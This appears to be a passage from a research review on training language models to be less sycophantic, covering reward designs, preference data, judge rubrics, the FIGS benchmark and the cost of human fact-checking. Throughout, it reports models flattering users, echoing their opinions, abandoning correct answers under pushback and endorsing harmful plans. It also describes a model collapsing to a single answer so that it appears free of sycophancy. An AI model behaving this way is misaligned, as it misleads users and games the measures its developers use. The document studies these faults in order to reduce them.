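Acceptance of wrong answers fell by 16 to 17 points in all five models, though each still accepted more than half of them. A third part of the test measures how much more a model praises a text when the user claims to have written it, and this gap shrank by 2 to 7 points.

An independent replication would be valuable. With 200 questions, every rate should be a multiple of half a percentage point, but only Llama 3.1's rates are. The others may come from fewer usable answers or from an average of several runs. The rates also fell by surprisingly similar amounts across five different models.

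The improvement did not extend to every kind of pressure. In another test, which hid the pressure in the user's story, Llama 3.1 improved when the story mentioned an expert or a consensus. But when the user had invested years in a view, it kept its position on opinion questions slightly less often after training (93.1%, down from 93.4%). Mohsin and colleagues also report that training did not reduce acceptance of flawed premises or siding with users in moral conflicts. Users who want reassurance may apply these kinds of pressure more often than they claim credentials such as a Nobel prize.

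The experiment's biggest gap is that it didn't compare the five terms with a single score. Every model trained on the five terms started from the same kind of data, which was designed to expose sycophancy. A single judge who marked down answers that gave in to the user might have achieved as much. GRPO receives only the total, so any single score that ranked the answers the same way would train the policy in nearly the same way. Separate terms may help developers construct a good total, but the experiment can't show that they are necessary.

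*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), like *Pressure, What Pressure?*, reports an improvement whose cause is unclear. Its reward had terms for information, prediction and correctness, and was based on Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that favours answers that turn out to be more common than expected. The researchers expected the prediction term to do little by itself, because it doesn't depend on the model's answer, but it reduced sycophancy nearly as much as the full reward. They could not explain this, though they suspect that the instructions in the prompt discouraged agreement whatever the reward. Chance may also have contributed, since each version was run only once.

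With the information term alone, the model collapsed into giving the same answer to every question, with an accuracy of about 50%. It appeared to have no sycophancy because it never changed its answer under pressure. A fall in sycophancy is therefore an improvement only if the model still answers questions correctly.

### Verdicts from everyone affected

Much advice can't be checked against a correct answer, as when a user asks who was right in a family argument. In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026) simulated the people whom the advice would affect and had each of them judge the same answer separately.

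In one example, a busy academic asks whether it is all right to have AI write their conference reviews. A fixed copy of the model lists people with a stake and keeps the most relevant: the papers' authors, the conference organiser who relies on the reviews, and the academic's partner. The model being trained then writes several possible replies, some from another person's point of view, because it would otherwise mostly endorse the user and leave nothing to compare.

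The fixed copy next labels each reply as endorsing the user or pushing back, and predicts whether each person, including the user, would accept or veto it. A reply that everyone accepts becomes the preferred answer in a pair, and a reply that anyone vetoes becomes the rejected one. The model learns from these pairs through a variant of DPO. Like a rule that uses the lower of two groups' scores, a veto prevents the user's enthusiasm from offsetting someone else's objection.

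| Test | What it measures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | Gap between how often the model and human advisers endorse the user | 17.8 points | 8.0 points |
| Statements of intent to cause harm | How often the model endorses the plan | 34.4% | 3.4% |
| Conflicts in which an online community blamed the user | How often the model clears the user | 75.0% | 34.1% |
| One conflict told by each side in turn | How often the model clears both | 62.9% | 26.6% |

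These effects are large, and the last test is hard to pass by flattering people, because the model has to blame one of the two narrators. Still, the vetoes depend on whether a reply endorses the user, and the tests measure much the same thing. A model trained this way could also become too ready to blame users, an error that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues measure separately. They also found that some trained models replied as if they were one of the people in the dispute and described their own hurt feelings. An extra round of training fixed this.

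The method does not require asking users whether an answer was fair. The model guesses how absent people, such as partners or colleagues, would vote, but no human rater checked whether real partners or colleagues would have voted the same way.

### Four scores averaged into one

Tülu 3 is one of the three open model families that Yang and colleagues examined. According to *Tulu 3* (2024), its developers built the preference data by taking four answers to each request and having GPT-4o rate each one from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. They averaged each answer's four scores, used the answer with the highest average as the chosen one, and picked the rejected one at random from those with lower averages.

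The smaller Tülu 3 model learned from 271,409 pairs. About 7% came from a different procedure, in which GPT-4o rewrote a request to relax one of its conditions. A reply to the rewritten request served as the rejected answer to the original.

Yang and colleagues tested this model before and after its preference training:

| Form of sycophancy | Before preference training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Echoing the user's opinion | 84.8% | 92.0% |
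| Giving up a correct answer under pushback | 50.9% | 45.1% |
| Social sycophancy when giving advice | 74.5% | 73.7% |

The model gave up fewer correct answers but echoed users' opinions more. Most of the increase in echoing came from questions about philosophy. One possible explanation is that two of the four scores concern truth, which matters when a user disputes a correct answer in mathematics or medicine. But an answer can agree with a user's view of free will without making a false claim, and none of the four scores measures one-sidedness. A separate rating for bias might have reduced this echoing.

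This explanation is only a guess, because nobody trained a second Tülu 3 on a single overall score. The changes could equally have come from the choice of requests or from the models that wrote the answers. Still, the case shows that sycophancy can increase even when four qualities are scored separately.

Averaging also discarded most of the information in the separate scores. Suppose a flattering answer gets 5 for helpfulness, 5 for instruction-following, 4 for honesty and 1 for truthfulness, an average of 3.75. An answer that corrects the user and scores 3, 3, 4 and 4 averages 3.5, so training on the pair would teach the model to prefer the flattering answer. A developer who kept the four scores could drop such pairs, or never prefer an answer with a truthfulness score of 1.

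### When a named quality rewards agreement

Scoring a quality separately can also make sycophancy worse if agreeing with the user tends to raise that score. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this at Meta by training a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on scores from an LLM judge.

The researchers started with 3,602 values from a catalogue of values in real conversations with AI. They picked 20, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, because these seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. They then asked Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, to write a grading rubric for each value, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views", and the one for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

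Each value also got a second rubric that emphasised its opposite. The researchers trained one model with each of the 40 rubrics and another with a neutral judge. They tested the models on about 3,300 messages from users whose claims called for care or correction.

After 1,000 training steps, models trained on the rubrics that stressed a value agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of cases, compared with 36.93% for the opposite rubrics and 37.89% for the neutral judge. The 2.95-point difference between the paired rubrics is small, but it had the same sign for all 20 values. It was also still growing, from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 1.07 after 250 and 1.66 after 500. Supportiveness had the largest effect, at 5.98 points.

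The researchers repeated the test with 20 random values, and this time the effects went in both directions. So asking a judge about a named quality doesn't generally cause sycophancy; the harm depends on the quality and how the rubric defines it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn against using their figures to estimate how much sycophancy such rubrics cause in real assistants, because they selected the first 20 values to produce an effect and trained only one small model.

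The experiment is useful mainly as a warning about how individual questions are worded. It does not compare a single score with several, because each run used one rubric. Under the user-centricity rubric, the judge was instructed to reward answers that "treat the user as the authority on their own situation", which many developers might accept as a definition of helpfulness. This rubric could reward an answer that does not correct the resident who thinks the vote is on Friday. A developer can catch this problem before training by having the judge rate a flattering answer and a correct one for helpfulness, and checking which scores higher.

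Training language models to be warm can also reduce their accuracy and increase sycophancy, as Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher showed in a 2026 *Nature* paper cited by Bhattacharjee and colleagues. A developer might use the satisfaction score only to encourage kinder corrections, but a model that learns to sound warmer may also become less willing to correct users. Cheng and colleagues found that a warm style did not significantly change how people rated an answer. This is compatible with the *Nature* finding, which concerns how rewarding warmth in training changes a model rather than how people rate its answers.

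### Penalising agreement directly

Shapira and colleagues give a formula for their penalty on answers that accept a user's false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy on request x is

λ(x) = max{ 0, (1/β) · log( m₁ / m₀ ) }

Here m₁ is again the average of e^(β·r) among the base policy's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the average among its corrections. If m₀ is already higher than m₁, the penalty is zero and training proceeds as usual.

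The right penalty depends on the optimisation pressure. In the earlier example, where one agreeing answer in ten is unusually charming, no penalty is needed when β is 1, but the formula gives a penalty of 0.17 when β is 5. A developer who set the penalty during a trial run at low pressure and then trained at higher pressure would see sycophancy rise again.

Calculating a penalty for each request takes a lot of computation, and the results may not carry over to new requests. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single penalty for all requests that contain a false belief. This penalty keeps average sycophancy from rising, though sycophancy may still rise on some requests. Shapira's team cites a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy in best-of-N sampling.

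All of this requires a way to detect agreement with the user, which could be an LLM judge, a small model trained for the purpose, or a measurement of the policy's internal activity. Shapira and colleagues expect problems when the policy is trained against the detector, because users often only hint at their beliefs and assistants can endorse a belief through what they choose to mention.

Errors in the detector limit how far the penalty can reduce agreement. In the invented example where agreeing scores 0.2 higher and β is 5, a penalty of 0.2 keeps agreement at 50%. If the detector misses one agreeing answer in five because they endorse the belief only mildly, agreement rises to 57% with the same penalty. A penalty of 1.0 reduces it to 36%, but nearly all the remaining agreement is mild, and no penalty could reduce the total below about 35%.

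The penalty for agreeing with a false belief is similar to separate ratings because it also requires a separate judgement of the answer, much like HelpSteer2's box for false premises. It needs only this one judgement, while a full form needs four, but it does nothing about one-sided answers in which every claim is true.

Shapira and colleagues have not tested their correction in training. They think sycophancy is fairly easy to reduce once a reliable detector exists. It is not yet known whether their minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of preference training than a cruder one.

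### Debiased reward models and different data

Another approach is to keep the raters' choices but prevent the reward model from learning to reward agreement. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) tested such a method by adding the phrase "Yes, you are right." to a share of the training answers, such as 40%, which made the phrase an easy but unreliable sign of a good answer. A standard Bradley-Terry reward model generally had the lowest accuracy on ordinary answers, particularly when many of the training answers contained the phrase. The debiased model was often the most accurate, including on wrong answers that flattered the user.

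A fixed opening phrase is much easier to isolate than real agreement, which can extend throughout an answer. These results also measure how well a reward model picks the better answer, not how sycophantic an assistant would become after training on it. Removing a bias towards agreeable phrases also would not help when the raters share the user's mistake.

Developers can also change the examples a model learns from. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) uses pairs of prompts that differ only in a hint from the user. One asks "What is 2+2?" with two options, and the other adds that the user likes the wrong option. The method trains the model to answer both prompts the way it answered the plain one. The researchers generate these answers with the current model, because answers from an older model could teach it outdated standards or weaker skills.

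This data is easy to produce because nobody has to rate the answers. Like the five-part reward of Mohsin and colleagues, it uses unpressured answers as the reference. Both can teach a model to give the same answer with or without pressure, but neither corrects an answer that was wrong from the start. Accuracy ratings from a well-informed annotator could correct such answers. Mohsin and colleagues also say that earlier fine-tuning on synthetic examples helped models withstand follow-up pressure but transferred poorly to other kinds of prompt.

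Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest changing the preference data instead. They would label each comparison by whether the user's claim is valid, then rebalance the data so that raters' preference for agreement isn't concentrated in cases where the assistant should correct the user. They did not train a model on rebalanced data. The labels would in effect be accuracy ratings of the user's message, which most rating forms don't include.

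The simplest remedy on the data side would be to remove sycophantic examples, perhaps from the fine-tuning data used before preference training, since Yang and colleagues found most of the sycophancy in their three model families already in place by then. However, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) conclude in *FIGS* that nobody has yet established a remedy at the training stage, and they cite two cases in which carefully filtered data still produced sycophancy. The first, in a paper by Blank and colleagues whose title says that sycophantic agreement "transfers with neutral data", involved preference optimisation. The second, in an essay by Engels and Nanda on why simple safety filters fail, involved supervised fine-tuning.

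If a model can pick up sycophancy from data that look neutral, checking examples one at a time may not be enough. DPO, for instance, trains a model on the difference between chosen and rejected answers. If the chosen answers tend to come from a more agreeable model, small differences in style might teach the policy to resemble that model, even when no single answer flatters anyone. A filter based on accuracy and bias ratings would also miss this. Developers would still need to test the trained model, however good the ratings of its data.

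### Sycophancy and coldness

Reducing sycophancy can make an assistant neglect the user's feelings, which a single measure of sycophancy would miss. For example, a user might say that the earth is flat and that friends have just humiliated them for believing it. An assistant that agrees the earth is flat is sycophantic, but one that lectures the user on physics and ignores the humiliation has also failed. Pulipaka and colleagues built FIGS, a set of 500 simulated conversations, to measure both faults.

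A language model plays the user for ten turns and adapts to what the assistant says. An LLM judge then scores each transcript separately on whether the assistant's judgements followed the evidence and on whether it acknowledged the user's feelings and choices accurately. In 390 of the conversations the user tries to provoke sycophancy, and the other 110 test how the assistant responds to feelings.

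With ordinary instructions, eight current models failed on sycophancy in 26% to 64% of the relevant conversations. Seven of the eight rarely failed on feelings. When the instructions told the models to put accuracy first, sycophancy fell sharply in all eight, but failures on feelings rose in all eight as well. The figures for two of the models show the trade:

| Instructions | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophancy | Gemini 3.8 Flash: feelings | GPT-6 Astra: sycophancy | GPT-6 Astra: feelings |
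|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |

A developer who measured only sycophancy would have counted the second set of instructions as a clear success.

The researchers then wrote instructions that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth, and tried them on four of the models. Gemini 3.8 Flash failed on sycophancy in 24.9% of conversations and GPT-6 Astra in 8.2%. None of the four models failed in more than two of the 110 conversations about feelings. Sycophancy was still 5 to 18 points higher than with the accuracy-first instructions, so some of the trade-off remained. The researchers had tuned these instructions by hand to score well on their own rules, so other tests might show a smaller benefit.

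This is some of the best evidence for keeping the two judgements apart, but it comes from giving instructions to finished models, so training on two scores might work less well. Of the replies the judge cited as evidence of sycophancy, 94% came after the assistant's first reply, yet most rating forms ask about a single answer. An accuracy score for the first reply would miss an assistant that gives the resident the right day and then accepts Friday three messages later.

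Pulipaka and colleagues release FIGS for evaluation only. They advise against training on separate scores from its judge, because a model trained that way would learn to satisfy how the judge applies ten rules, and the test would then stop measuring the behaviour that the rules describe.

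## What separate ratings cost

Most of the extra cost of separate ratings comes from scoring accuracy. A rater can press thumbs-up after reading an answer, but to score its accuracy they also have to check whether its claims are true. The total cost also depends on how many people rate each answer, how much training and supervision they need, and how much of their work the developer discards.

### Staffing HelpSteer2

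The best-documented case is HelpSteer2, for which Wang and colleagues recruited about 1,000 annotators in the United States through Scale AI, a company that supplies such workers. Three people first rated each answer, and two more joined them if the first three's helpfulness scores differed by more than two points. The average was 3.41 raters per answer. If every answer had either three raters or five, about one in five needed the extra pair.

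The form asked for five scores, a safety verdict and a confidence rating, and had seven checkboxes for particular faults. At least two other people then reviewed each rating, so every rating took at least three people's time.

Wang and colleagues excluded roughly half of all the ratings and kept 21,362 rated answers. If they kept three ratings for each of these answers, they kept about 64,000 out of 128,000, so they collected about six ratings for every answer kept. The average of 3.41 ratings per answer therefore probably leaves out much of the discarded work, such as ratings by people whom the supplier later removed.

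Discarding ratings made the rest more consistent, but it can also remove the best ones. Suppose five people rate the flattering answer to the resident. Three trust the date and give the answer 4 for helpfulness, while two look the date up and give it 0. HelpSteer2 kept the three ratings that agreed most, so its rule would keep the 4s and discard the 0s from the two people who checked. The rule may still help with ordinary answers. In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) looked at early cases in which one person rated an answer much lower than four others did, and found that the outlier tended to be mistaken.

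The first HelpSteer dataset was much cheaper per answer than HelpSteer2. It used about 200 annotators and one rating per answer, and Wang and colleagues kept 37,120 rated answers. But when NVIDIA later trained the same 70-billion-parameter model on each dataset, the reward model trained on HelpSteer scored 66.1 on RewardBench, while the one trained on the smaller HelpSteer2 scored 88.8. More careful rating probably explains only part of this gain, because HelpSteer's answers also all came from one model and many of its requests were business tasks with a long text attached.

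### Scoring answers or comparing them

In *HelpSteer*, Wang and colleagues argue that scoring answers one at a time scales better than comparing them. Scoring n answers to the same request takes n scores, while comparing every pair takes n(n − 1)/2 judgements.

The argument assumes that raters judge every pair separately. Ouyang and colleagues instead had annotators rank all the answers to a request at once. When a request has only two answers, as in HelpSteer2, one comparison replaces two scores. Asking about several qualities multiplies the number of judgements in either format, although a rater needs to read each answer only once.

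### Why NVIDIA moved away from separate scores

NVIDIA's next release cast doubt on the value of the extra questions. The HelpSteer2 annotators had also chosen between the two answers to each request and explained their choice. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) published these choices and tested several ways of training a reward model. A model trained on all five scores got 92.4 on RewardBench, and one trained on helpfulness alone got 93.0. The second was also simpler to use, because nobody had to decide how to weight the scores.

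A developer who only wants to rank ordinary answers could reasonably conclude from this that one question is enough. RewardBench does not measure sycophancy, so the result provides little evidence about it. The correctness scores were so similar to the helpfulness scores that dropping them removed little information. Accuracy scores from people who had checked the facts might have added more.

In HelpSteer3 (2025), NVIDIA replaced the five scores with written comments. Wang and colleagues explain that a low score for correctness may not show where the mistake is, especially in an answer thousands of words long. In a comment, an annotator can identify the mistake, such as the wrong day for a vote. More than 7,000 annotators from over 80 countries took part, and three to five of them commented on each answer. Each comment was 50 to 250 words long and began with a verdict on how helpful the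 answer was. A separate group then edited some of the answers to fix the faults.

A companion dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), has 40,476 comparisons of the same kind of answers. For each one, annotators said which answer was better and by how much, and explained why in one or two sentences. They needed relevant degrees for scientific requests and software experience for code. The researchers used human specialists rather than language models playing that role because they knew of no evidence on how well the models do it. They also noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists despite having the strongest models.

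Neither paper gives cost as the reason for dropping the scores, and writing a comment surely takes longer than ticking five boxes. Longer tasks also tempt people to take shortcuts. Early in the HelpSteer3 project, some editors ignored the comments and made their own changes, often shortening the answer. Wang and colleagues think this was partly because deleting text is easier than writing it. Raters who check facts face a similar temptation, since marking a claim as accurate is easier than looking it up.

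### Measured times and prices

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) took 170 answers that language models had written to questions about misleading claims on Japanese social media, and split them into 1,913 claims. Three professional annotators judged whether each claim was true and how important it was to the question. The researchers had already collected up to ten web pages for each claim from a list of approved sites.

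Even with these pages supplied, 5,856 judgements took 294 hours, or about three minutes each. Having all three annotators judge a claim cost about $7.50. An average answer contained 11.3 claims, so checking it fully took each annotator about 34 minutes and cost about $85 in total. Much of this money was spent on claims that got no verdict. The annotators could not settle 29% of the claims from the pages, and another 9% were opinions or other statements that nobody could check.

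Finding the evidence can take far longer than judging it. In a trial for *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), a fully focused annotator took more than four hours to check one document of about 400 words, and spent most of that time collecting evidence. By contrast, freelancers with fact-checking experience earned $2 per paragraph for *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) and spent only three to five minutes on each. Only a tenth of the paragraphs had a second annotator, so the researchers had little chance of catching one person's mistakes in the rest.

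| What the rater checked | Source | Time per rater | Price per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| One claim, with web pages supplied | Niwa and colleagues | About 3 minutes | About $2.50 |
| One sentence, with web search | Jain and colleagues | 2.4 to 4.6 minutes | – |
| One medical claim, against a published review | *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* | About 6 minutes | – |
| One paragraph | *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* | 3 to 5 minutes | $2 |
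| One document of about 400 words, with no evidence supplied | *Factcheck-Bench* | More than 4 hours | – |

Some researchers have avoided this expense. *FactAlign* (2024) cites a 2023 estimate by Min and colleagues that checking one generated text by hand costs $4, and uses an automatic checker instead.

### A budget for 20,000 answers

Suppose a developer wants ratings for 20,000 answers, about as many as HelpSteer2 kept. With N answers, k raters for each, t minutes per rating and an hourly wage of w, the raters' pay is

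cost = N · k · (t / 60) · w

With k = 3.41 and w = $20, the total is about $45,000 if an overall score takes two minutes. Adding an eight-minute accuracy check raises it to about $227,000. Questions about helpfulness, bias and satisfaction would together add only about $23,000 if each took 20 seconds.

The two minutes and the eight minutes are both assumptions. Two minutes seems reasonable, since the crowdworkers in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* typically spent less than three minutes checking a pair of answers. We can replace the eight minutes with an estimate based on the pace that Niwa and colleagues measured. They classed about a quarter of the claims, or 2.8 per answer, as directly answering the question. At that pace, checking only these would take about eight and a half minutes.

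| Accuracy check, in addition to the overall score | Extra minutes per rater | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $45,000 |
| Every answer, assumed time | 8 | $227,000 |
| A random fifth of the answers, assumed time | 8 | $82,000 |
| Every answer, only claims that directly answer the question, measured pace | 8.5 | $239,000 |
| Every answer, all claims, measured pace | 34 | $816,000 |
| A random fifth of the answers, all claims, measured pace | 34 | $200,000 |

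These totals are probably too low, because they cover only the time spent rating, at an average of 3.41 ratings per answer. If the developer needed six ratings for every answer it kept, as the HelpSteer2 figures suggest, the $227,000 would become $400,000. The hourly rate may also be higher. Niwa and colleagues report a price that works out to about $50 per hour of annotators' time, though this may include more than wages. At that rate, every total in the table would be two and a half times as high.

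Training raters also costs money, and this cost depends on the number of raters, not the number of answers. At ten minutes per answer, the 35-answer test for the first HelpSteer's annotators would take nearly six hours. If the developer paid for this time, testing 1,000 people would cost about $117,000, and testing 200 would cost about $23,000. The $227,000 budget would pay for about 11,400 hours of rating, or only 11 hours for each of 1,000 people. A smaller team would spend a larger share of its paid time on real ratings, but would take longer to finish and bring fewer points of view.

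### Users who skip the form

Users rate answers without pay, so a longer form costs the developer no wages. But fewer users may fill it in, and those who do may differ from those who don't. The annotation projects above can't be used to measure this, because their raters were rating as a job. A limited search in October 2026 found no published response rates for short and long forms in AI assistants, so the size of the effect is unknown.

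Suppose, as an invented example, that 90% of users like a flattering answer and 50% like an answer that corrects them. If pleased and annoyed users are equally likely to respond to a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, the ratings show the true gap of 40 percentage points. Now suppose that 10% of pleased users and 30% of annoyed users complete a four-question form. Then 75% of the completed forms for the flattering answer are favourable, compared with 25% for the correction. The gap is now 50 points, so a reward model trained on satisfaction ratings from the form would penalise corrections more than one trained on the button ratings.

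The bias could also go the other way if annoyed users were more likely to give up on the form. A developer could find out by randomly giving users the short or long form and comparing the average satisfaction scores. If the averages differ, the longer form has changed who answers or how they answer.

### Ways to economise

A developer can keep a user form short by asking each user one question, chosen at random. It still collects ratings of every quality, though fewer of each. A reward model can learn from such incomplete ratings, as ArmoRM did. But the developer can't see how one person rated the same answer on two qualities, so it can't tell when a user disliked an answer she considered accurate.

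A developer using paid annotators could ask only one of each answer's raters to judge accuracy. In the budget with an eight-minute check, this would reduce the total from $227,000 to about $99,000. But there would be no second opinion on accuracy, and Jain and colleagues found that majority verdicts were more accurate than one person's.

Checking a random fifth of the answers is cheaper still, at $82,000. Those 4,000 answers would be plenty for measuring how often the assistant is wrong. If a quarter of its answers were false and the raters judged them correctly, the estimate would usually be within about 1.3 percentage points of the truth. But training needs examples of the mistakes the developer wants to prevent. If 2% of the answers accepted a user's false belief, a sample of 4,000 would contain about 80 of them, compared with 400 in the full set. A developer concerned about sycophancy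 could instead check the answers to users who had stated a belief. This would find more examples, but the sample would no longer show the assistant's overall accuracy.

Raters can also save time by checking only the claims that directly answer the question. But in the data from Niwa and colleagues, 180 of the 250 false claims were in supporting details or irrelevant remarks, so this method would have missed 72% of the errors. Errors in supporting details can matter. When the resident asked for help deciding how to vote, the day of the vote was a supporting detail, but getting it wrong could have made her miss the vote.

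A developer can also have ordinary raters check every answer and send experts only the ones they disagree about. Suppose the raters give a quick accuracy verdict within their two minutes and disagree about a fifth of the answers. If an expert earning $60 an hour then spends 20 minutes on each of these, the experts cost $80,000 and the whole project about $125,000. This method relies on the raters disagreeing when an answer is false. Crowdworkers in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* missed at least 91% of false answers written in an authoritative tone. Even if three such raters made their mistakes independently, about 75% of these answers would get past all three, and no expert would see them. The developer would do better to send experts some undisputed answers as well.

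LLM judges are much cheaper than people for simple labels. In *Large Language Models as Financial Data Annotators* (2024), labelling 3,598 items with GPT-4 cost $24 to $51, compared with an estimated $389 for one human annotator taking 45 seconds per item at the US minimum wage. These figures give only a rough idea of the saving, because checking facts takes more steps and prices have since changed. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* suggests that time limits and fatigue may affect human annotators on long factual answers but not an AI checker. However, LLM ratings can come with legal restrictions. In *HelpSteer*, Wang and colleagues avoided GPT-4 ratings partly because OpenAI's terms did not allow customers to use its output to develop competing models.

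A developer can use a smaller set of human labels to calibrate the judge. Let h and f be the shares of true and false answers that the judge accepts, measured on answers that people have checked. If the judge accepts a share q of all the answers, the true share p that are accurate is

p = (q − f) / (h − f)

For example, if h is 0.95, f is 0.30 and q is 0.80, then p is about 0.77. This corrects the average, but it doesn't show which accepted answers are false. The judge would still give an accuracy reward to 30% of false answers, and training would reinforce them.

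Human labels can be more useful for training if they show when the AI rater is likely to be wrong. Jain and colleagues sent people only the sentences on which their AI rater was least certain, about 15% of the total. If the same approach cut human checking time to 15% of the assumed eight minutes, the budget would fall from $227,000 to about $72,000, plus the cost of running the AI. But people would no longer check claims that the AI rater confidently misjudged.

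Calibration also has to use claims like the ones the judge will check. Niwa and colleagues tested six language models as fact-checkers, and all six were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supporting details. Supporting details were far more numerous, so the weakness did not show in overall accuracy. The models also did worse when they had to find the relevant passage in long or multiple sources. A judge calibrated mainly on supporting details, with the relevant passage supplied, would look more reliable than it is at checking the claims that answer users' questions.
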